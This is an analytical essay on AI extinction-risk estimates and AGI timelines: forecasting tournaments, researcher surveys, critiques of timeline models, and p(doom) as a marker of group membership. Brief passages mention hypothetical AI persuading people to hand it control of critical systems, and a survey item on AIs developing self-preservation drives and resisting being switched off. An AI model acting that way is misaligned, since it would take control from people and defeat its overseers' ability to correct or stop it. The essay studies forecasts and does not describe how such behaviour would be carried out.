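The conclusion is narrower than the essay's title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people, for example by banning the open release of AI models, based on an AI extinction forecast that nobody can explain to the people affected. They don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. They think that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan even advises one of the expert panels described below.

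### Experts against superforecasters

If judgement were a good guide here, careful forecasters who talked for long enough might end up with similar figures. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on the risks, forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, among other things. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages, with incentives for accuracy. Participants could also earn money by persuading others.

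According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the answers were spread out like this:

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

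The groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, and estimates within each group vary even more. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument with money at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems.

Waiting until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts was impractical, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid policies. But it relies on the truth being the easiest answer for everyone to converge on, and now that the institute has published 3% and 0.38%, future forecasters could aim for those figures instead.

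Predictions about other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the one Narayanan advises, asked experts which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. The institute first reported that experts gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% probability, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario when the time came. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected the report after the blogger and computational physicist titotal and others objected.

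The tournament also included shorter-range questions, partly so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check whether the more accurate forecasters held particular views on extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Their record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably have questioned whether accuracy on subjects like renewable energy is relevant to forecasting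 extinction.

### What they disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and that neither moved much. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers in the next few years would bring them closer together. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

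The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics weren't confident that humanity could live with very powerful AI. They mainly doubted that things would go that badly wrong this century. A p(doom) with a 2100 deadline is therefore partly an estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, and evidence about the speed of AI progress should change a sceptic's figure more than further argument about alignment.

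LEAP's 2026 figures fit this. Between May and June, the institute asked the panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
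|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figure for 2100 rises from 2% to 10% if progress is rapid. The experts didn't have to estimate how likely rapid progress is to give the 10% figure, which removes one source of disagreement, but both figures are still judgements.

### When the answer format changes the answer

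The institute also found a problem with how people express small probabilities. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was orders of magnitude lower when people answered with odds ("1 in so many") than when they answered with a percentage.

Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 1% when asked for a percentage, because it's the smallest whole one. The same person, asked to complete "1 in ...", might write a million. The second answer is 10,000 times smaller, even though the person has learned nothing in between.

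One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably much weaker in the tournament, because most experts there had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. He also said there had been very little research on how people forecast low probabilities. The experiment casts the most doubt on polls in which members of the public estimate the probability of something they have hardly considered. It doesn't explain why AI experts and superforecasters differ, since both groups used the same format.

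### What 1,489 researchers think

The AI Impacts survey is the largest source of figures from AI researchers. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about a tenth, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of these, 1,489 answered one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their mean estimate was 18.2% and their median was 10%. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

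The low response rate matters if people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Suppose the other nine tenths would have averaged 5%. The mean for everyone would then be

(0.1 × 18%) + (0.9 × 5%) ≈ 6%

That 5% is invented, and the people who didn't respond could just as well be more worried than those who did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at these venues. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand how it works. The exact wording of the extinction question seems to matter little, since the general version alone gave a mean of 18.3%.

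Wording still affects the survey's timelines far more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that by 2098 every occupation could be automated. The gap between the two dates is 56 years, down from 69 in the 2023 round.

The answers barely cluster around the median of 10%, so it is weak evidence of a collective view. The writer Richard Hanania points out that the quartiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. These are also all round numbers, which suggests that many people chose a size of risk (tiny, real, large) and then a number to match, and that the difference between 10% and 12% means little.

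A smaller survey by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same range of opinion. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at the same university put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it was low and the evidence very weak. A third group thought too little was known to give any estimate. In most surveys, people with that view either leave the question blank or give a number they don't believe in.

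AI systems have now answered the AI Impacts question as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 models from 33 developers, each asked five times. The 10% figure matches the researchers' median but does little to confirm it. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of discussion of p(doom), so their figure is probably borrowed too.

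The philosopher Carissa Véliz treats the spread of estimates as the main finding. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her view that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% chance that a group of nine forecasters gave in 2023 of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. The two figures cover different outcomes and different centuries, so some of the gap isn't real disagreement. The range of estimates within the tournament supports her view better, because everyone there answered the same question. She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about the probability.

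### Timelines against the data

Timeline forecasts can be checked against events in a way that p(doom) estimates can't. The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* has had the most scrutiny. In June 2025 titotal went through the model's code and concluded that its basic structure was hard to justify.

The main complaint was about the shape of the curve. METR's data showed that the length of task AI can manage had been growing exponentially, with a roughly constant doubling time. The model's two main forecasters each gave about 40% probability to that trend continuing and about 40% to each doubling taking less time than the last. In the second case, the curve reaches infinity on a date that depends only on the doubling times, regardless of whether AI can now do one-second or one-hour tasks, so the current task length has surprisingly little effect on the forecast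 it seems to anchor.

titotal also showed that the data couldn't settle which curve was right. Two of the faster-than-exponential curves in the critique have three adjustable parameters each, and both follow METR's measurements closely. On one, AI can do tasks of any length by 2030. On the other, it can do tasks that take a person a few months. And the model treated the starting time horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own graph shows wide error bars.

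Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, checked titotal's draft for factual errors. He accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes, but disagreed with titotal about method and about what such models are for. Others in the discussion thought it was unfair to attack a forecast for relying on guesses, because all forecasting does. One commenter defended the model on the grounds that it made its assumptions easier to criticize, even if it wasn't likely to persuade anyone who didn't already expect AI to speed up its own development. That seems right, and titotal's critique is the best example of such criticism.

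The newer AI Futures Model still depends heavily on the same assumption. When one reader reset it so that doublings neither sped up nor slowed down, the Automated Coder didn't arrive in the model until 2042. In early 2026, titotal found that METR's plain exponential had held up well for nearly a year, with no sign of the faster curve.

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared such forecasts with newly published figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their AI systems succeed at the work that staff actually give them. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The task lengths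 in the original *AI 2027* scenario were too long by a factor of more than 100.

Some of the gap was already known. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and someone who knows the work well can be up to ten times faster. The *AI 2027* forecasters had also warned that real work might be harder for AI than tests are. A constant gap wouldn't delay the forecast milestones for long, since a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, or about 27 months at one doubling every four months.

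Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short period, and staff may give AI messier tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Still, OpenAI's data directly measure what the Automated Coder forecast is about, and they're a good reason to distrust any date that comes mainly from extrapolating test results. The AI Futures Project had already started to rely less on time horizons in August.

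Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that opened on 20 April, asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Each group's median was between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam puts at four hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it has since solved one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites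 a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

Alexander reports two explanations from people who study forecasting. The first is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so this may be one mistake that shows up on many questions, and even good forecasters make some mistakes. The second is that forecasters usually do best by starting from historical rates and adjusting a little, but this technique may fail in AI, where reasoning from a big idea such as "more computing power gives better AI" has done better. If the second explanation is right, the superforecasters' low extinction figures deserve less weight, since many of those figures seem to be based on expecting slower progress.

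### Smaller disasters as a check

Forecasters can work around the missing track record by predicting AI disasters small enough to survive and common enough to count. The project Harford describes, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters, does this. The project, called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, involves Tetlock and covers losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, as well as deaths on the scale of a billion. Its forecast for the largest kind of catastrophe by 2050 is 8.5% from all causes and under 5% from AI.

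LEAP asked a similar question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it does happen, experts and superforecasters both expect even odds that it happens by 2035. This forecast can be scored within a decade or so.

Scoring the LEAP forecasts of a smaller AI disaster won't do much to settle the argument about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than AI experts were, yet on LEAP they give a smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts do. If one happens, that will slightly favour the group with the lower p(doom). The two studies didn't use the same experts, so the comparison is rough. Someone can expect AI to cause a terrible infrastructure failure and also expect people to react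 in time, and some LEAP members gave roughly that reason for a low catastrophe figure.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why counting deaths doesn't help much either. Researchers can estimate the chance of a giant terrorist attack by plotting the sizes of past attacks and extending the line. AI has caused too few deaths for a reliable line. If someone drew one anyway, it would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would be describing today's AI, and people are worried about AI that doesn't exist yet.

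Expert panels don't agree on smaller disasters either. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT. They considered 24 types of risk, and for 18 of these they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%. A catastrophe meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Taken as independent, 18 risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe:

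1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

They surely aren't independent, so the real total is lower. LEAP's experts, though, gave their event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031, for an event with a much lower threshold for deaths. Counting damage to democracy and privacy may explain some of the difference, but it's hard to believe it explains all of it.

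### Probabilities without frequencies

Some people conclude from this that nobody should give a number. Hinton comes close to that view. Harford quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" but adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Alexander has long defended the opposite view, that a probability can be meaningful without any frequency behind it. If a coin is bent but you don't know which way, you should still give heads 50%. That's the right number to bet with given what you know, even though it doesn't show that you know less about this coin than about a fair one. A listener who wants to know how much knowledge is behind an estimate has to ask separately. On this view, part of what bothers Narayanan and Kapoor is listeners' habit of assuming that a figure like "10%" has a tested method behind it.

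Another reply is that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a mayor must decide whether to evacuate a town below a volcano. An evacuation would cost $10 million, and an eruption with everyone at home would do $1 billion of harm, nearly all of which an evacuation would prevent. Staying put makes sense only if the chance of an eruption is below about 1%, so a mayor who calls the risk unknowable and does nothing is acting as if it were below 1%. In the same way, a government that decides to regulate AI heavily, or hardly at all, is acting on an implied probability.

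This argument works better against the view that nobody should think in numbers than against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They can accept that every policy implies some range of probabilities and still insist that a state must be able to explain its reasons before it limits what people do. The mayor can point to a seismograph, but a minister who bans a product because of a survey median has no comparable evidence, and critics can cite a different median. Inaction needs justification too, though, because if no estimate is good enough to support a burdensome restriction, none can show that the restriction is unnecessary.

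Stating numbers also makes it easier to see who was wrong, as a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum. This argument holds for timelines and 50-death disasters, where people will eventually see what happened, but hardly for extinction. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute suggests a more modest use for extinction forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that central banks follow. Economists have run some of these surveys since the 1960s, and they learn from how the answers change. By the same logic, we may learn more from the rise in the AI Impacts median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 than from either figure alone.

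How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would remove about 0.04 percentage points of risk if the risk is 0.38% (the superforecasters' median), 0.3 points if it is 3% (the tournament experts' figure), and a full point if it is 10%. A cheap measure, such as making AI companies report serious accidents, could be worth it at any of these figures. Stopping AI development for a decade might be worth it at 10% but not at 0.38%, and the existing estimates are too far apart to help much with that decision.

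## What a stated number says about the speaker

However shaky a P(doom) or timeline estimate is, listeners learn something from it about the person who gives it. They use the number to place the speaker in a camp, and from the camp they guess what the speaker knows, whose side they're on and how seriously they take the risk. Listeners can do this before anyone has discussed how AI works.

People in San Francisco asked Levin for her P(doom) so often that she compares the question to a comment about the weather. At a house party, a product manager named Diana gave her number as 35 percent and said that Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, was at about 60. She also knew the numbers of several famous people, including 95 for Yudkowsky, who has complained about the habit of quoting them. When Levin's turn came, she saw no way to avoid answering. She said "maybe twenty", if only because she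 is an optimist by nature, so her answer probably reflected her temperament more than the risk from AI.

Outsiders draw conclusions about the speaker too. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's "over 10%" sounds scientific, as if he knew something other people don't. She also restates his forecast as a chance of destruction by 2030, although he said within the next decade.

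### What different answers convey

*In partial defence of p(doom)* is a LessWrong post whose author asks people who build AI at the leading companies for their p(doom). If they answer below 1%, the author assumes that they don't know the arguments, or are "maybe dumb in some ways", and sometimes explains the situation to them. If they answer 80%, the conversation moves on to what someone in their job should do. The author's own p(doom) is around 80%, so people pass this test by agreeing with the author.

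The table gives some likely inferences within the safety community, next to other explanations for the same answer.

| Answer | What a listener may infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hasn't read the arguments, or sides with the AI companies | Has read them and rejects a premise, or expects people to slow down in time |
| 10% | Takes the risk seriously but isn't extreme | Chose a safe round number |
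| 99% | Wants AI development stopped, and may think it's too late | Is describing what happens if nobody changes course |
| A refusal, or "1% to 50%" | Is dodging, or isn't used to probabilities | Is honestly unsure, or objects to the question |

A p(doom) as low as 0.1% can mislead badly. One LessWrong user has met people whose p(doom) is low because they think racing ahead is so obviously dangerous that humanity will slow down. Someone who hears only the number will take it to mean that AI companies can safely carry on, which is the opposite of what these people believe.

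The meaning of a 10% P(doom) depends on the audience. Among AI researchers, it is the median answer. But when the figures reached millions of ordinary people in September 2026, Axios described odds of 10% and 20% as chilling.

A wide range is more informative than it looks. Under King's post, a commenter argued that any p(doom) could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so they all amount to "somewhere between 0% and 100%". Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A p(doom) of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the range would run from about 1% (1 to 90) to 53% (10 to 9). Someone who says "1% to 50%" therefore disagrees with both LeCun and Yampolskiy, though a listener who wants to know which camp they belong to will probably find the answer evasive.

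Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), defends the question as a rough sorting device. He thinks the answer may give only about one bit of information, which is whether the guest is between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. More than a third of his guests don't accept that range. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had put his figure above 90% and Ball had put his below 0.1%.

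Shapira's show also sorts people by their reasons for rejecting the argument for doom, which distinguishes their views better than p(doom) does. *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* (Shapira, 2026) presents a session at Manifest, a gathering of forecasters, rationalists and AI researchers. His producer polled the audience on p(doom) and then went through eleven "stops", each a reason to reject the argument. The poll took under a minute and a half, and the stops took more than 40 minutes. Of two people who both say 1%, one might get off at the first stop, because they think AGI isn't coming soon, and the other at the eighth, because they think researchers can solve alignment even for superintelligence. They would disagree about most of the stops in between.

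Stating a number can also reveal alarm that doesn't show in ordinary conversation. One LessWrong commenter describes AI safety researchers who seem cheerful and, if asked, call the risk "high", as a climate scientist would say of climate change. The commenter says some of them think they and their children will probably die, but that this comes out only when someone asks for their p(doom).

### King's badge

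*Stop talking about p(doom)* calls the term a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to a group. King had noticed that people worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and that many have started giving a high p(doom) to signal membership or start a conversation. In a footnote, he recalls a joke on Twitter that too low a p(doom) could now get you turned away from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". He accepts that such signals can make people feel at home, but he objects that p(doom) is also supposed to be an estimate, and people who want to fit in have a reason to change it.

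King also thinks the badge helps opponents. Once a group has a recognisable slogan, critics can name it, and "doomer" is catchier than an argument about probability. They can then dismiss everyone called a doomer as soon as one of them argues badly. The label has since spread well beyond hostile critics. Kaste's NPR story *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* uses "AI Doomers", in quotation marks, for people who want to slow AI down. The label can cover both someone with a P(doom) of 20% and someone with a P(doom) of 99%, who may want quite different policies. It also makes a forecast sound like a personality trait. One LessWrong user, who calls himself a pessimist about AI because he sees many problems that look fatal, dislikes it when people treat his pessimism as a character flaw instead of a considered opinion.

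The best objection in the comments was that King was wrong to blame the term "p(doom)", because believing that AI may well kill everyone marks a person out far more and is easier to mock. King replied that people react to phrases more than to ideas. His example was Republicans who are happy to legalise drugs if someone describes the policy in right-wing terms. He was another example himself, since he avoids the label "effective altruist" because of its association with atheism, but very much wants to slow down AGI.

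The commenter is probably right that dropping the term wouldn't break up the group. If everyone said "I think there's a 60% chance AI kills us" instead, listeners would sort people just as quickly. King's evidence is also thin, since he labelled the post "complete speculation", informed mainly by arguments on Twitter, where people perform for an audience more than elsewhere.

### Two clusters of experts

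*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some data on whether views about AI risk cluster into camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics. At most about ten were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

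Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
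| Technical AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it won't have goals of its own, that we can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Each worldview is a cluster of statements with correlations of at least 0.25, which is a fairly low bar. Field didn't show that the participants divide into two groups, and many may hold a mixture of these views.

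The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ much more on whether anyone could switch it off. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, and the average participant in each of the three groups leaned that way.

Field also asked participants how well they knew four AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another term, "scalable oversight", means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

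Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the link is weaker than Field's word "strongly" suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for roughly 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in the answers.

### Ignorance, membership or honest disagreement

The correlation has several possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worried. People who are already worried may also be more likely to learn them, since hardly anyone comes across "coherent extrapolated volition" (another of Field's terms, for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) without already being interested in AI risk. And people learn the vocabulary partly by knowing others who use it, so a test of knowledge also partly measures membership in the community.

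Field's study included a small experiment. Each participant read either one of three short warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, and 24 participants had dropped out before the final part. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the case, since a ten-minute survey is very different from years of reading, and most participants had probably met some version of the argument before.

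Informed people disagree about the risk. Half of Carlsmith's reviewers put it at 2% or below after reading his report, and the superforecasters' estimates stayed far below the AI experts' after months of argument. So someone who hears "below 1%" and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the arguments will sometimes be wrong, more often in some groups than in others.

Suppose that a fifth of people who know the arguments give a P(doom) below 1%, as do half of those who don't. In a hypothetical group of 100 people from an ordinary machine-learning department, 30 of whom know the arguments, 41 would give a figure below 1%, and 35 of those (85%) wouldn't know the arguments. In a hypothetical forecasting workshop of 100 people, 90 of whom know the arguments, 23 would give a figure below 1%, and only five of those (22%) wouldn't know them. An organiser who learned in the department to take a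 figure below 1% as a sign that someone doesn't know the arguments, and did the same at the workshop, would explain instrumental convergence to many people who had already rejected the argument.

The number therefore does indicate a speaker's group, and the group also reflects real differences of opinion. People join the AI safety community because they're worried, so its members would give high numbers even if nobody ever shaded an estimate to fit in. King's claim is true only if people give different numbers than they would if nobody were listening.

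### Who counts as having long timelines

People also use "short timelines" and "long timelines" as camp labels, and the boundary between them keeps moving. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In 2019, critics of short timelines attacked forecasts of AGI within 20 years. Around 2021, two LessWrong users argued about whether a forecast of *more* than 20 years was now "long".

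The first user objected that calling a 20-year timeline "long" made a radical position sound like the consensus. The most thorough forecast at the time, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, had a median about 35 years away. The second user, who expected AGI much sooner, answered that if people could say he had short timelines, he could say theirs were long. The forecasters he respected had medians from two to 40 years away, and he thought anyone who said 50 was being "pretty silly". The first user worried that this supposed agreement came from people copying each other, since hardly anyone had published a defence of such early dates.

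The second user thought copying had pushed dates later. He had once polled readers on their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the timelines were notably shorter in the independent impressions. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it, or were evasive about their reasons, because they feared the reasons would help someone build AGI. Outsiders also thought short timelines were crazier. Both users agreed to stop saying "short" and "long" and to use numbers. That seems the right way to end the argument, though the labels stayed in use.

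By August 2026, the latest median forecast for the Automated Coder among the AI Futures Project's three forecasters was January 2030. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 now has long timelines by that group's standards. In 2016, the same date would have seemed uncomfortably soon, and they would have had to defend it.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known case that social pressure shortens timelines is "The AI Timelines Scam", a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. It opens with an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI closer. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

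Taylor first argues that people in the field have a reason to give early dates, because a project attracts more funding if it promises big results soon. She points to the Human Brain Project, which got €1.3 billion from the European Union after its founder predicted a simulated human brain by 2019. Fear of rivals has a similar effect. When Japan announced an ambitious AI programme in 1982, American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programmes of their own. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to get government support.

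Taylor also describes how the field has treated its critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he attacked AI research in 1965, AI researchers at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Taylor had felt some pressure herself when a well-regarded person working on AI risk discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments on timelines, in case people who thought them through built AGI sooner. She didn't think most people were consciously lying, but she suspected motivated reasoning, in which people deceive themselves as well as others.

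Scott Alexander replied that he could imagine an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards almost any view. Examples of bias are weak evidence that short timelines are exaggerated if you would find such examples either way. Taylor answered that courts let each side present its case separately because one usually turns out stronger, and that she couldn't have written an equally good essay about the opposite bias without lying.

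Other commenters suggested that many AI researchers had lived through "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after overblown promises, and had learned that distant dates sounded scientifically respectable. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all said publicly at the time that AGI was far away. This weakens one of Taylor's examples, because she had treated LeCun's impatience with the AI critic Gary Marcus as part of a pattern that protected short timelines.

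Both biases seem real, and nobody in the exchange could say which was stronger. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they'd feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a good start. Six years later, one commenter returned to admit that they had badly underrated AI's practical impact and that its boosters had been broadly right in 2019. That still doesn't tell us whether the boosters were biased, since people with an incentive to praise something can also be right about it.

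### Numbers and jobs

A job applicant has a more direct reason to know the right numbers. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) describes a skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. After attending an Effective Altruism Global conference, the applicant said, "Oh, I get it now."

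According to gergo, the applicant had lacked "context", which includes knowing the community's concepts, its favourite books, its leading figures and even its "top opponents", such as LeCun. The post lists questions that hiring managers ask themselves about a candidate, including whether the person has thought deeply about timelines and how much they'd have to argue with someone who just doesn't "get" some things. For senior roles that need a lot of context, gergo expects managers to prefer a less experienced person who has it over a more experienced one who doesn't.

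A hiring manager at a small AI safety group disagreed in part. He didn't care whether applicants knew the in-group language, and he had deliberately tried to hire outsiders. But it was "very important" to him that applicants took AI risk and "short-ish AI timelines" seriously.

All this is anecdotal. No employer in the discussion reported asking for a p(doom) or rejecting anyone for giving the wrong one, and nobody compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. It's also reasonable for an organisation that works on catastrophic risk to want staff who believe the risk is real. (gergo tells applicants not to fake their level of worry, partly because they wouldn't do well in a job where they couldn't be honest.) Still, if employers select for short timelines, agreement among their employees is weak evidence that short timelines are right.

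### When it pays to shade a forecast

Forecasters in other fields face similar incentives. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen have modelled forecasters who want to look well informed. In their models, how forecasters earn credit determines which way they shade their forecasts.

Suppose that most people expect AGI in 2040, and that a forecaster has private evidence that alone points to 2030. She gives that evidence and the general view equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2035. Her listeners know how she weights the two, so they can infer from her forecast that her evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they'll judge her by how close that evidence came to the actual date.

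If a speaker expects AGI in 2035 and the consensus is 2040, she would like listeners to think that her evidence pointed to 2035. Had it done so, her honest forecast would have been halfway between the two dates, so she says 2037 or 2038, which is closer to the consensus. If listeners see through this and stop taking exact dates at face value, she can credibly tell them only something rough, such as "sooner than most people think". That is close to the single bit that Shapira hopes to get from a p(doom).

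Competition for a prize pushes the other way. Suppose ten forecasters must each say whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and those who turn out to be right share the prize equally. All ten think there's a 20% chance that it will. If nine say no and the tenth joins them, her expected share is

0.8 × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.08

If she says yes, she can expect

0.2 × 1 = 0.20

A commentator who hopes to become famous for one bold call can do better by predicting something she thinks is unlikely, because if she is right she won't have to share the credit. A researcher whose boss wants sound judgement probably has less reason to do this.

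Neither model fits p(doom) well, because both depend on an outcome that listeners can check. Even if humanity survives, someone who said 60% can say we were lucky. Harford's point that a forecast can build a reputation without coming true applies especially well here. Only the people listening now can reward someone for stating a p(doom), so the safest answer is close to what they already believe, which might be 25% at a safety summit and 10% at a machine-learning conference.

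### Telling a signal from a belief

To test whether a stated p(doom) is partly a social signal, researchers could randomly vary whether people give it anonymously or under their own names, and whether they expect AI safety researchers or AI company executives to read it. If people give similar numbers in every condition, they probably mean what they say, but if the numbers move towards the expected readers' views, part of each number is a signal. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends asking the question but concedes that people may not want to share an unusual belief, or even hold one, when they can easily see which beliefs are accepted.

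The test would miss people who have sincerely absorbed their friends' number, since they'd give it anonymously too. One LessWrong user wrote that he had never used a model to produce a timeline and went by which numbers felt right. Another replied that such feelings would mostly track social incentives. The first said it was more like imagining how surprised he'd be if everyone was still alive in 30 years, though he admitted he couldn't fully observe what his gut was tracking. To detect this kind of social influence, someone would have to follow people over several years and see whether their numbers change when they move to a new city or employer without learning anything new about AI.

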